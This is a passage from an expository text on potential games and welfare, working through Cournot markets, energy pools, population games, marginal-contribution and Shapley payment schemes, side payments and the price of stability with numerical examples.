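When firm $i$ produces a little more, $dq_i$, the price falls by $b\,dq_i$. The market is closed, so the net purchases of everyone else, consumers and rival firms together, equal firm $i$'s sales $q_i$. They gain $b\,q_i\,dq_i$, and $W$ therefore rises by that much more than the firm's profit does. Adding these amounts up as the firm's output goes from 0 to $q_i$ gives $\tfrac b2q_i^2$. If we subtract this term for every firm, we get a function that changes by exactly the deviating firm's profit:

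$$P=W-\frac b2\sum_iq_i^2 .$$

Multiplying out $Q^2$ turns this into

$$P=aQ-b\sum_iq_i^2-b\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j-\sum_iC_i(q_i),$$

which is the potential that Monderer and Shapley found.

The firms therefore act as if they were maximising total surplus, including the consumers' share, minus a penalty on the size of each firm. For a given total output, the penalty is proportional to the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares that competition authorities use to measure market concentration.

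In the opening section's example, two firms face a price minus unit cost of $12-Q$. In equilibrium each makes 4 units and earns 16, and $W$ is 64. If one firm makes a fifth unit, the price falls by 1 and that firm's profit falls to 15. Its rival loses 4 and the consumers gain 8.5, so $W$ rises by 3.5. The penalty rises from 16 to 20.5, so $P$ falls by 1, the same amount as the firm's profit.

With $n$ firms that have the same constant unit cost $c$, each produces $(a-c)/(b(n+1))$ in equilibrium. Total output is then $n/(n+1)$ of the efficient level, $(a-c)/b$. The missing fraction of output is $1/(n+1)$, and the lost surplus is a triangle whose area grows with the square of that fraction, so

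$$\frac{W_{\max}-W}{W_{\max}}=\frac1{(n+1)^2}.$$

The Cournot loss is 25% of maximum welfare with one firm, 11.1% with two and 0.8% with ten. The loss with two firms is the same share as in the energy pool with an average price, but it soon becomes negligible with more firms.

A potential can also exist when a market maker moves the good between several markets, as a grid operator does with electricity. Cai, Bose and Wierman (2017), in *On the Role of a Market Maker in Networked Cournot Competition*, let the market maker maximise a weighted sum of the surpluses of consumers, firms and itself. If it maximises $W$, $W$ minus the penalties in all the markets is still an exact potential, because the market maker's choices don't affect the penalties. If it maximises only the consumers' surplus, it has more reason to bring goods to a market when a firm there produces more, but the firm has less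 reason to produce when the market maker brings in more. These responses have opposite signs, so the game has no exact or weighted potential.

Cai and his co-authors also find that a market maker that wants high welfare should not clear the market by maximising welfare, because the firms adapt to whatever rule it commits to, and another rule can lead them to an equilibrium with higher welfare.

### One large player among many small ones

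The Cournot loss shrinks so fast because all the firms are the same size. If one firm stays large, adding thousands of small competitors may not reduce the loss.

Suppose the price is $12-Q$, one large firm produces at no cost, and many tiny firms each have a unit cost of 4. The tiny firms expand until the price is almost 4. The large firm produces 4 units, because the 4 it would earn on another unit equals what it would lose on its existing sales. The tiny firms make the remaining 4 units at a cost of 16. Total welfare $W$ is then 96 − 32 − 16 = 48, two thirds of the maximum of 72.

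Tsitsiklis and Xu cite an earlier proof by Johari and Tsitsiklis that no Cournot market with linear demand does worse than this. If the large firm were a monopoly, it would produce 6 units and $W$ would be 72 − 18 = 54. The small competitors lower the price from 6 to 4, but they also take over production that the large firm could do at no cost. Tsitsiklis and Xu give another example in which a monopoly produces more welfare than Cournot competition.

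Their main result concerns convex demand curves, which flatten as output grows. The guarantee depends on the ratio of the curve's steepness at the equilibrium to its average steepness between there and the efficient output. It is two thirds when the ratio is one and falls towards zero as the ratio grows. A steep curve at the equilibrium makes holding back output profitable, and a long flat stretch beyond it means that many units worth more than they cost are never made.

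The same problem arises among buyers. *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2009) studies a scheme that Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for sharing a communication link. Each user bids the total amount they will pay. The link divides its capacity $C$ in proportion to the bids, so the price per unit is the sum of the bids divided by $C$.

Kelly showed that the outcome is efficient if users treat the price as fixed. A user who anticipates that a higher bid raises the price will bid less. If $U(d)$ is the value of receiving $d$ units and $\mu$ is the price, such a user stops where

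$$U'(d)\left(1-\frac dC\right)=\mu .$$

A user with 1% of the link stops buying when another unit is worth about 1% more than the price, so the loss is tiny, while a user with half of the link stops when another unit is worth twice the price.

Suppose the link has one unit of capacity. One user values it at 2 per unit, and many tiny users value it at 1. The tiny users bid the price up to 1. The large user then takes half the link, because 2 × (1 − ½) = 1. Total welfare is 1 + ½ = 1.5, whereas giving the large user the whole link would produce 2.

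Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that this is the worst case, so the equilibrium always achieves at least 75% of the maximum. They also considered other schemes in which each user submits a single number and everyone pays the same price per unit. Under mild conditions, none of these has a better guarantee than Kelly's. If the link can charge different users different prices, some schemes have fully efficient equilibria.

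*Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* (Johari, 2004) makes the same comparison when buyers face a rising supply cost, and when producers compete to meet a fixed demand, as in many electricity markets. In each case the market is efficient if everyone treats the price as fixed, and generally loses some efficiency if they don't.

### A continuum of players

Theorists can rule out large players by assuming a continuum of players, each an infinitely small part of the population. Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, describes this as the limit of growing populations, in which each player's effect on each other player shrinks. In the energy pool with an average price, a buyer's effect on each other buyer also shrinks, but the number of other buyers grows just as fast, so the buyer's total effect on them does not shrink.

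Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, defines a potential for such games. Let $x_i$ be the mass of people who choose strategy $i$, and let $F_i(x)$ be the payoff to that strategy when the whole population is distributed according to $x$. If one person switches strategy, their payoff changes but $x$ doesn't, so no function of $x$ can record the deviation. Sandholm therefore uses derivatives. A function $f$ is a potential if, for every pair of strategies,

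$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=F_j(x)-F_i(x).$$

When a small mass of people moves from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$, the potential changes at a rate equal to the payoff each of them gains.

Sandholm's 2001 definition required each derivative of $f$ to equal the corresponding payoff. Checking this meant specifying payoffs for populations larger or smaller than the actual one, and the condition could hold for one choice of these payoffs and fail for another. The newer definition uses only differences between payoffs in the actual population. Sandholm proved that the two definitions are equivalent, because whenever the newer condition holds, payoffs for other population sizes can be chosen so that the older one holds too.

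The cross-derivative test also has a counterpart under the earlier definition. Adding people who choose $j$ must change the payoff to $i$ by as much as adding people who choose $i$ changes the payoff to $j$.

If payoffs sum to total welfare, then $W=\sum_kx_kF_k(x)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_j}=F_j(x)+\sum_kx_k\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

The last term is the effect that adding people who choose strategy $j$ has on everyone else. $W$ is a potential only if this term is the same for all the strategies available to a person, so that switching between them does not change everyone else's total welfare.

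We can check this in the energy pool. Let $D$ be the mass of households that buy a unit worth 27 cents, with $D$ between 50 and 100, and let local supply be 50. The average price is $30-500/D$ cents, so a household gains $500/D-3$ by buying rather than going without. The potential and total welfare are therefore

$$f(D)=500\ln D-3D,\qquad W(D)=1500-3D .$$

The potential rises all the way to $D=100$, where everyone buys, while $W$ falls by 3 cents for each additional unit. Their slopes differ by $500/D$, which is 5 cents at $D=100$, the same as in the finite pool.

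In this version, $W$ is not a potential, even though no household can change the price and the budget balances exactly, which are the two assumptions behind the proposition of Fabi and colleagues. With a continuum of households, infinitely many vanishing changes in the others' payoffs can add up to a nonzero total.

Milchtaich proved that in a population game even a local maximum of the potential is an equilibrium, and that if the potential is concave, every equilibrium is a global maximum. The function $f$ above is concave, so within this range the only equilibrium is the one where everyone buys.

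### Approximate potentials

With finitely many players, we can measure how close $W$ is to being a potential. A function $P$ is an approximate potential with error $\varepsilon$ if, at every unilateral deviation from $s$ to $s'=(t_i,s_{-i})$,

$$\bigl|[u_i(s')-u_i(s)]-[P(s')-P(s)]\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

If $s$ maximises such a function, then $P(s')-P(s)\le0$ for every deviation, and so

$$u_i(s')-u_i(s)\le P(s')-P(s)+\varepsilon\le\varepsilon .$$

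No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from $s$, so $s$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of language-model workers. The team's expected performance is the approximate potential, and the error depends on how strongly the workers' subtasks interact.

When the players' payoffs sum to $W$, the error of $W$ as an approximate potential is the largest amount by which any one player's deviation changes the other players' total payoff.

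In the Cournot market where the margin is $12-Q$, suppose there are $n$ firms and each can make at most $12/n$ units. When a firm deviates, everyone else's total payoff changes by at most half the square of the firm's largest output, so the change in $W$ differs from the firm's own gain by at most $72/n^2$. For ten firms this error is at most 0.72, or 1% of the maximum welfare. $W$ is highest when each firm makes 1.2 units and the price equals the cost. From there, a firm does best by cutting its output to 0.6, which raises the margin to 0.6 and earns the firm 0.36, less than the error bound. With 100 firms the bound is 0.0072, and the most a firm can gain by deviating from the welfare maximum is 0.0036.

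In the energy pool with the mid-market rate, the error is 10 cents regardless of the pool's size. A household that buys a unit when the pool has a surplus pays 20 cents. The pool gives up only the 10 cents the grid would have paid for that unit, so the other members together gain 10 cents.

Welfare in the pool is highest when 50 households buy. One more household that joins pays about 20.2 cents for a unit worth 27 cents, so it gains about 6.8 cents, which is within the error. But all 50 excluded households join, because each gains at least 2 cents by doing so. Each one lowers $W$ by 3 cents, so together they lower it by 150 cents.

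## Choosing payments that make welfare the potential

In the energy pool, households kept joining although each one that joined lowered $W$ by 3 cents. A designer who could rewrite the pool's payments would want each household to gain or lose exactly what everyone together gains or loses. Each payoff must then be $W$ plus a term the player cannot influence:

$$u_i(s)=W(s)+h_i(s_{-i}).$$

The only free choice is the functions $h_i$. They don't affect anyone's decisions, but they determine how much money the scheme needs. The players create $W$ and receive $nW+\sum_i h_i$ between them, which leaves a treasury outside the game with

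$$W-\sum_i u_i=-(n-1)W-\sum_i h_i .$$

If this is negative, the treasury has to pay in.

### Two agents and two sites

Two agents each choose site A or site B. If at least one agent chooses a site, that site creates a fixed value, which is 10 for A and 4 for B. Total welfare is 10 if both choose A, 14 if they choose different sites, and 4 if both choose B.

Suppose the agents at a site share its value equally. The budget balances, and the game has an exact potential. A site adds its full value to the potential if one agent uses it, and its full value plus half that value if two do. The potential is 10 + 5 = 15 with both agents at A, 10 + 4 = 14 when they split, and 4 + 2 = 6 with both at B.

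Both agents end up at A. If one leaves for B, its payoff falls from 5 to 4 and the potential falls from 15 to 14, but $W$ rises from 10 to 14 because the other agent's payoff rises from 5 to 10.

Another balanced scheme pays each agent half of $W$ wherever they go. An agent's payoff then rises from 5 to 7 if they leave A, so the agents split up. As with the partners who shared everything equally, $W$ is only a weighted potential. Marden and Wierman, in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, object that each player needs to know every other player's choice to calculate their own payoff, which is usually impractical.

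### Marginal contribution payoffs

A marginal contribution payoff equals $W$ minus what $W$ would be if the player took a fixed default action $s_i^0$:

$$u_i(s)=W(s)-W(s_i^0,s_{-i}).$$

The player cannot influence the second term, so $W$ is an exact potential. Marden and Wierman use this payoff, also called the wonderful life utility, for problems such as sensor placement, with doing nothing as the default action.

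When both agents are at A, either one could do nothing and the other would still create 10, so each contributes 0 and receives 0. When they split up, the agent at A receives 10 and the agent at B receives 4. When both are at B, each receives 0. An agent who moves from A to B while the other stays at A now gains 4, and $W$ also rises by 4, so the agents split up.

The treasury keeps all 10 when both agents are at A, but nothing when they split. In other games it has to add money. If a site created 10 only when both agents were there, each agent's marginal contribution would be 10, so the treasury would have to pay out 20 and add 10 of its own.

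The designer needs only two values of $W$ for each player. When $W$ is a sum over sites, the designer needs only the welfare from the player's own sites, with and without that player.

Changing the default changes the payoffs but not the incentives, because every move still changes the mover's payoff and $W$ by the same amount. If site A is the default, each agent receives 0 when both are at A and −10 when both are at B. If they split, the agent at A receives 0 and the agent at B receives 4.

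### Groves transfers

When players receive values directly and the values sum to $W$, the designer can use the Groves transfers described earlier, which pay each player the others' total value plus $h_i(s_{-i})$. Player $i$'s payoff is then $W+h_i(s_{-i})$.

The transfer doesn't include the player's own value, so the designer doesn't have to know it. Suppose the agents share each site's value equally, and agent 2 has a private cost $c$ of reaching B. If both are at A and agent 2 leaves, agent 2's share falls from 5 to 4 and the transfer rises from 5 to 10. Agent 2 gains $4-c$, which is also the change in $W$ including the cost, so agent 2 leaves only if $c$ is below 4. The designer does need the other players' values. If these are private too, the players have to report them, as in the announcement game that Laffont and Maskin studied.

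With $h_i=0$, each agent receives all of $W$, so the treasury pays out $W$ a second time. This second payment is 10 when both agents are at A, 14 when they split, and 4 when both are at B. Setting $h_i=-W(s_i^0,s_{-i})$ gives the marginal contribution payoffs again.

### Charging for harm

A designer can also leave the existing payoffs in place and charge each player for the harm they do to the others, compared with taking the default action:

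$$\tau_i(s)=\sum_{j\neq i}\left[u_j(s_i^0,s_{-i})-u_j(s)\right].$$

If the original payoffs sum to $W$ and a player who does nothing gets 0, then

$$u_i(s)-\tau_i(s)=\sum_j u_j(s)-\sum_{j\neq i}u_j(s_i^0,s_{-i})=W(s)-W(s_i^0,s_{-i}).$$

With the fee, each agent's payoff equals its marginal contribution to total welfare. When both agents are at site A, each reduces the other's share from 10 to 5, so each pays a fee of 5 and is left with 0.

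Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026), in *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, use such a fee in a game where investors divide fixed budgets among projects. The game has finitely many players, though each can choose any division of their budget. If player $i$ invests $x_{ik}$ in project $k$ and the others invest $z_{ik}$ in total, player $i$ receives

$$\frac{a_kx_{ik}}{b_k+z_{ik}+x_{ik}}$$

from that project. The constant $a_k$ is the scale of the return, and $b_k$ can stand for money that people outside the game have already invested. The fee for project $k$ is the amount by which player $i$'s investment reduces the other players' return:

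$$\frac{a_kz_{ik}}{b_k+z_{ik}}-\frac{a_kz_{ik}}{b_k+z_{ik}+x_{ik}}.$$

Suppose a project has $a_k=12$ and $b_k=1$, and the others have invested 2. They receive 12 × 2/3 = 8. If player $i$ invests 1, the others receive 12 × 2/4 = 6, and player $i$ receives 3 and pays a fee of 2. Player $i$ is left with 1, which equals the increase in the players' total return from the project, from 8 to 9.

Without the fee, the game generally has no exact potential, because an investor's effect on a rival's marginal payoff depends on the size of the rival's stake. With the fee, $W$ is an exact potential, and the equilibria are exactly the profiles that maximise it. To set the fee, the designer needs each project's two constants and the total the other players have invested in it, but not how much each of them invested.

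$W$ includes only the players' payoffs. If $b_k$ is outsiders' money that earns the same rate of return as the players' money, the project always yields $a_k$ in total, and any gain to the players comes from the outsiders.

Sonin and colleagues leave open whether the fees can balance the budget. They can't if $W$ is to stay an exact potential at every profile, because a balanced budget requires the mixed derivative of $W$ with respect to all the players' choices to be zero everywhere. With two investors moving money between the same two projects, this derivative is always negative, since returns diminish in both projects. With more investors, it isn't zero everywhere either.

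In a large population, the designer can attach a price to each strategy, equal to the harm that one more user does to everyone else. With $x_k$ again standing for the mass of people who choose strategy $k$ and $F_k$ for their payoff, charging

$$p_j(x)=-\sum_k x_k\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_j}$$

leaves each user of $j$ with $F_j-p_j=\partial W/\partial x_j$. $W$ is then a potential in the sense that Sandholm defined for large populations. He proposed prices of this kind for road networks in papers from 2002 and 2005. The planner has to know how congestion affects travel on each route at the current traffic level, but not how much each driver wants to use it.

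### Giving the money back

Welfare remains the potential if a rebate to player $i$ does not depend on what player $i$ does, because the rebate then only changes $h_i$. A rebate that depends on total revenue usually does not meet this condition, because player $i$'s choice affects the revenue.

In the two-site example, the harm fees raise 10 when both agents are at A. If the treasury returns this equally, each agent gets 5 back and ends up with what they had before the fee. The same happens at B, so an equal rebate restores equal sharing at each site, and both agents stay at A.

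With $n$ players and an equal rebate, each player gets back $1/n$ of any revenue they cause. In a population with infinitely many people this fraction is zero, so $W$ remains a potential even if the planner returns all the revenue in equal shares.

Equal rebates are also harmless when the revenue is constant. In the energy pool that charges the average price, $D$ buyers pay $30D-500$ cents, which is 500 cents less than at the grid's price, whatever $D$ is between 50 and 100. The pool could instead charge every buyer 30 cents and give each of the 100 households 5 cents whether or not it buys. The budget still balances. A household that buys is left with 27 − 30 + 5 = 2 cents, as it was when all 100 bought at 25 cents. But it now gets 5 cents if it doesn't buy, so it gains 3 cents by leaving, exactly as $W$ does. (The scheme works only while the pool imports, so the price would have to fall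 once only 50 households buy.)

The two agents can't have a scheme this good, but they can have one that balances in almost every outcome. It starts from marginal contributions, and the treasury then pays each agent 5 if the other is at A and charges each agent 5 if the other is at B. Neither agent can influence its own adjustment, so $W$ remains an exact potential.

| Payments | Both at A | Split (agent at A, agent at B) | Both at B | Treasury's balance (both at A, split, both at B) | Exact potential |
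|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares at each site | 5, 5 | 10, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 15, 14, 6 |
| Half of $W$ each | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | $W/2$ |
| Groves transfers, $h_i=0$ | 10, 10 | 14, 14 | 4, 4 | −10, −14, −4 | $W$ |
| Marginal contributions | 0, 0 | 10, 4 | 0, 0 | 10, 0, 4 | $W$ |
| Adjusted marginal contributions | 5, 5 | 5, 9 | −5, −5 | 0, 0, 14 | $W$ |

Under the adjusted scheme, the treasury collects money only if both agents go to B, which happens in no equilibrium. However, the payment to an agent at one site now depends on who is at the other site.

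No choice of $h_i$ can remove the last imbalance, because the earlier test for an interaction among all the players gives 10 − 14 − 14 + 4 = −14 for $W$, not the required 0.

### Sharing exactly what each site creates

A designer who has no treasury may insist on dividing each site's value among the agents who are there. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value. Imagine that the agents at a site arrived in random order and that each received what they added on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders. If $S$ is the set of agents at the site and $W(T)$ is the value that a group $T$ would create there, agent $i$ receives

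$$\sum_{T\subseteq S\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|S|-|T|-1)!}{|S|!}\left[W(T\cup\{i\})-W(T)\right].$$

At site A, each agent is equally likely to arrive first and add 10 or to arrive second and add nothing. Each receives the average, 5, which is the same as under equal sharing.

Monderer and Shapley's paper on potential games considers games in which each player decides whether to join a group. Those who join divide the value the group creates, and those who stay out get a fixed amount. The paper proves that, among the rules that always hand out exactly the value created, only the Shapley value always gives a game with an exact potential.

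We can see why by setting the fixed amount to 0. A player who joins to complete the group $S$ must gain $P(S)-P(S\setminus\{i\})$. These gains have to add up to $W(S)$, so

$$P(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\left[W(S)+\sum_{i\in S}P(S\setminus\{i\})\right].$$

This determines $P$ one group size at a time, and $P$ then determines each agent's share, so only one rule can work. At site A, $P$ is 10 for one agent and (10 + 10 + 10)/2 = 15 for two.

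By the formula, the Shapley potential equals total welfare $W$ only when nobody's contribution depends on who else is there. For two players, setting $P=W$ gives $W(\{1,2\})=W(\{1\})+W(\{2\})$, and a larger group must likewise create the sum of what its members create alone. In the neighbours' project, $W$ could be an exact potential because the neighbour outside a pair paid the two inside it. Such payments are impossible if each site's value goes only to the people at that site.

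Equal shares differ from Shapley values when some players contribute more than others. Marden and Wierman give an example in which site X creates welfare of 6 if player 1 is there, with or without player 2, and 4 if only player 2 is there. Site Y creates 5 with only player 1, 1 with only player 2, and 10 with both.

| Player 1, player 2 | $W$ | Equal shares | Shapley values | Marginal contributions |
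|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |
| X, Y | 7 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Y, X | 9 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Y, Y | 10 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 5 |

With equal shares, this game has no pure equilibrium. If both players are at X, player 1 moves to Y, player 2 follows, player 1 goes back to X, and player 2 follows again. With Shapley values, the only equilibrium is for player 1 to choose Y and player 2 to choose X, which gives $W = 9$. With marginal contributions, both choose Y and $W$ reaches its maximum of 10, but the payoffs sum to 14, so the treasury must add 4.

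### Which sharing rules always give an equilibrium

In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) ask which sharing rules guarantee a pure equilibrium. In their model, each player chooses one or more resources, such as sites or roads, and each resource creates a value that depends on who uses it. A sharing rule sets what each user receives. It can depend only on the resource's value function and its users, and the amounts users receive need not add up to the resource's value.

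Their theorem holds the value functions fixed and lets everything else vary, including the number of resources and the choices open to each player. Every such game has a pure equilibrium if and only if the rule is a generalised weighted Shapley value of some function $W'$. Here $W'(S)$ is the total the rule distributes to a group $S$, so $W'$ equals $W$ exactly when the budget balances. "Weighted" means that some orders of arrival can be more likely than others, and "generalised" means that some players may always arrive before others.

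All these rules give potential games, though with unequal weights the potential is a weighted potential or a close variant. So a designer who wants every such game to have a pure equilibrium gains nothing by considering rules that don't give potential games.

Marginal contributions also fit this description. When both agents are at site A, they receive nothing, so $W'$ is 10 for either agent alone and 0 for the pair. The Shapley value of $W'$ gives each agent ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Conversely, equal sharing at A pays each agent their marginal contribution to a function that is 10 for one agent and 15 for two (15 − 10 = 5). This function is the potential we found above.

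Generalised marginal contributions are therefore an equivalent way to describe the same rules. They take less computation, since a Shapley value can require the value of every subset of users, and 20 users have over a million subsets. But they make the budget harder to control.

The theorem does not apply to each game separately. *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games* (Gopalakrishnan, 2013) notes that other rules may work if the designer knows more about the players' choices, and mentions one for coverage games in which each player can select only one resource.

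### Why local sharing can't always support the best outcome

An equilibrium can have low welfare. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, prove that if payoffs are local, scalable and budget-balanced, the designer cannot guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium. Payoffs are local if each player's payoff depends only on the resources they use and who else uses them. They are scalable if, roughly, the designer can apply the same rule to a resource whatever the rest of the game looks like.

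With just the two sites, every local, balanced rule leads to less than the maximum welfare in some game. Such a rule gives a lone agent the whole value of a site. When both agents are at A, it divides 10 between them, so at least one of them gets 5 or more. Suppose it is agent 1, and consider a game in which agent 2 can only go to A while agent 1 can choose either site. Agent 1 gets at least 5 at A and 4 at B, so it goes to A. $W$ is then 10, although it would be 14 if agent 1 went to B. If agent 2 gets 5 or more instead, the same thing happens in the game with the roles reversed.

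For a single game, a suitable rule may exist. In the original two-site game, the designer can give agent 1 all 10 whenever both agents are at A. Agent 2 then prefers the 4 at B, and the only equilibrium has agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B. But $W$ is not a potential, because if agent 1 is at B and agent 2 is at A, agent 1 gains 6 by moving to A while $W$ falls by 4.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe a value function with diminishing returns to extra users. For every weighted Shapley value, there is a game with this value function whose best equilibrium reaches only half of the maximum welfare. Marginal contributions always make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they don't balance the budget.

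### Payoffs that depend on a state

Marden and Wierman (2009), in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, had already proposed a solution in which payoffs can depend on an additional variable, called a state. Their 2013 paper shows that adding a state to a potential game overcomes the impossibility above and removes the need to compute Shapley values.

For the two sites, the state can simply be the order in which agents arrive. Suppose each agent receives the value they added to their site when they arrived, so the first agent at A receives 10 and the second gets nothing. This rule is local and balances the budget. In the game where agent 2 can only go to A, agent 1 gets nothing at A if agent 2 was there first, and so chooses B. The best outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

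But the best outcome is an equilibrium only in the right state. If agent 1 reached A first, it stays there and keeps the 10, and $W$ remains 10. $W$ isn't a potential either, since agent 1 would lose 6 by moving from A to B while $W$ would rise by 4.

Li and Marden (2013), in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, get a stronger guarantee by adding a state to the game. Each agent in a network chooses a number, and the designer wants to minimise a convex cost that depends on all the numbers. Agents can communicate only with their neighbours, so they may not know what distant agents have chosen. The state records each agent's number and its estimates of the others' numbers.

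In each round, an agent can change its own number and pass parts of its estimates to its neighbours. The neighbours' estimates gain what the agent's lose, and the rules keep the sum of the $n$ agents' estimates of any number equal to $n$ times that number, so an estimate on which all the agents agree must be correct. Each agent's cost is the original objective, evaluated at its own and its neighbours' estimates, plus a penalty for disagreement between neighbours.

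The result is a state-based potential game. In any given state, when one agent changes its action, its cost changes by the same amount as a common function of the state and the actions. A further condition links this function's values from one state to the next. An equilibrium consists of a state that no longer changes and actions such that no agent can lower its cost by changing its own. Li and Marden prove that these equilibria are exactly the solutions of the original problem. The potential differs from the original objective because it also includes the estimates and the penalty. Because the agents are machines whose costs the designer writes, nobody has to pay for the penalties. With people, the designer would have to create these incentives with money.

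### Promises made before play

Agents can also pay one another without a designer. With equal sharing at each site, suppose agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at B. Agent 2 would gain 1 by moving to A, but agent 1 would lose 5, so agent 1 can offer agent 2 a payment of 2 for staying at B. Agent 1 then receives 8 and agent 2 receives 6. Agent 2 would get only 5 by moving, so it stays.

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies promises of this kind, which the sender pays only if the recipient does not deviate from a prescribed strategy. It requires that the payments promised to a player be at least as large as that player's best gain from deviating, and that the total a player promises to any group be no more than the most that player could lose if the group deviated. In the example, the promise has to be at least 1 and at most 5. The payments always balance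 because they go from one player to another.

They prove that such promises can support any profile that maximises $W$ in a polymatrix game, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player interactions. Every two-player game is polymatrix. In the proof, they set every promise at its upper limit, so a player who deviates forfeits at least as much as the others lose.

This still does not make $W$ a potential. At the upper limit, agent 1 promises 5 if agent 2 stays at B, and agent 2 promises 2 if agent 1 stays at A. Both then receive 7 at the prescribed profile. Agent 2 would lose 4 by moving to A, and agent 1 would lose 10 by moving to B. Each loss equals the fall in $W$, but private and total changes match only for moves away from the prescribed profile. For example, if both are at A and agent 1 moves to B, agent 1 loses 3 (the payoff falls from 5 + 2 to 4) while $W$ rises by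 4.

A player might withdraw a promise and then also change strategy. Liu and colleagues give a two-player game in which these combined deviations prevent any payment plan from making the best outcome a Nash equilibrium of the full game, which includes the promise stage. For their own scheme, they prove the weaker result that no player gains by changing only their promises or only their later strategy. In any finite game, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the full game if a mediator can combine the payments and strategies into a single binding offer that each player accepts or declines as a whole.

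If players can promise any amount for any outcome, promises can make matters worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* illustrates this finding, due to Jackson and Wilkie, with a version of Chicken in which two drivers swerve or go straight:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Total welfare $W$ is highest, at 3, when row swerves and column goes straight. But row can promise to pay column 20 only if that outcome occurs. Row would then get −19 there, so going straight is better for row whatever column does. Column therefore swerves, and row gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, but $W$ is only 2.

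The paper's remedy is to let players make promises in rounds, with a small fixed limit on how much each player can add for any outcome in a round. The promising continues only if everyone agrees. If someone departs from the plan, the others stop and play an equilibrium close to the original one. Starting from almost any equilibrium, the players can then reach any division of the maximum welfare that gives everyone more than they had. With equal sharing at the two sites, each agent starts with 5 at A, so they could end up with 7 each, or with 8 and 6.

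These are all equilibria of the game with promises, so the agents still have to agree on one of them and on who goes to B. They can refuse to continue at any round, which limits how much anyone can lose but also means they may end up back at A with 5 each. Promises in small steps therefore make good outcomes possible without making $W$ a potential.

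## What a welfare potential guarantees about equilibrium and learning

Suppose a designer has found payments that make $W$ an exact potential. As with any potential, the profiles that maximise $W$ are then equilibria, and $W$ rises with every profitable move by a single player. If players move one at a time, and only when they gain, they never return to an earlier profile, so in a finite game they eventually reach an equilibrium and stop.

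That equilibrium may not be the maximum. At an equilibrium no single player can raise $W$, but two or more players moving together might.

In the neighbours' project, with the payments that make $W$ the potential, $W$ is 0 if nobody takes part, −0.5 if one neighbour does, 0 if two do and 1.5 if all three do. A neighbour who joins alone loses 0.5, so everyone staying out is an equilibrium. If two joined together, $W$ would still be 0, but the third would then gain 1.5 by joining.

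If exactly one neighbour takes part, the outcome depends on who moves next. That neighbour gains 0.5 by leaving, which takes everyone back to 0. Either of the others gains 0.5 by joining, and then the third joins too.

In another equilibrium, each neighbour takes part with probability ¼. Joining then gives an expected gain of ¼ + ¼ − ½ = 0, so each neighbour is indifferent between joining and staying out. Expected welfare is 3 × 1/16 − 1.5 × ¼ = −0.1875, which is worse than if nobody took part.

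### The best and the worst equilibrium

In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues define the price of stability as the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium instead. When $W$ is an exact potential, the best equilibrium is optimal, so the price of stability is 1.

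In their own model, users build a network and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. Suppose three users need to reach the same place. They can share a link that costs 1.02, or use private links that cost 1, ½ and ⅓. Sharing has the lowest total cost, but each user's share is 0.34, so the user with the ⅓ link switches to it. The other two now pay 0.51 each, so the user with the ½ link switches too. The last user would then pay 1.02 alone, and also switches. In the only equilibrium, all three use their private links, at a total cost of 1.83, about 1.8 times the optimum.

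With $k$ users, the ratio in examples like this approaches $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the price of stability is never higher. In their potential, a link with cost $c$ and $x$ users contributes $c(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1x)$, so the potential is at least the total cost and at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$ times that cost. If users start from the cheapest network and make improving moves, the potential can only fall, so the equilibrium they reach costs at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$ times as much as the cheapest network.

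Now let each user pay only the amount by which the total cost would fall if they dropped out. The negative of the total cost is an exact potential. A user who leaves the shared link adds the cost of a private link and saves nothing, because the other two still need the shared one. So sharing is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. But if everyone starts with a private link, the first to switch to the shared link would replace a cost of 1 or less with 1.02, so separate links are still an equilibrium and the price of anarchy is still about 1.8.

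The total cost at an equilibrium can be much higher than the lowest possible cost. Suppose $k$ users can choose between a link that costs 1 and a link that costs $k$, and all of them use the expensive one. A user who switches adds 1 to the total cost, because the others still need the expensive link. No one switches, so the total cost stays at $k$ times the minimum. Making $W$ the potential therefore does not limit the price of anarchy.

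The ratios also depend on where we set the zero point for payoffs. In the neighbours' project, the best and worst pure equilibria have $W=1.5$ and $W=0$, so their ratio is undefined. If we add 1 to every payoff, no incentive changes, but the welfare values become 4.5 and 3, and their ratio is 1.5.

### When every equilibrium maximises welfare

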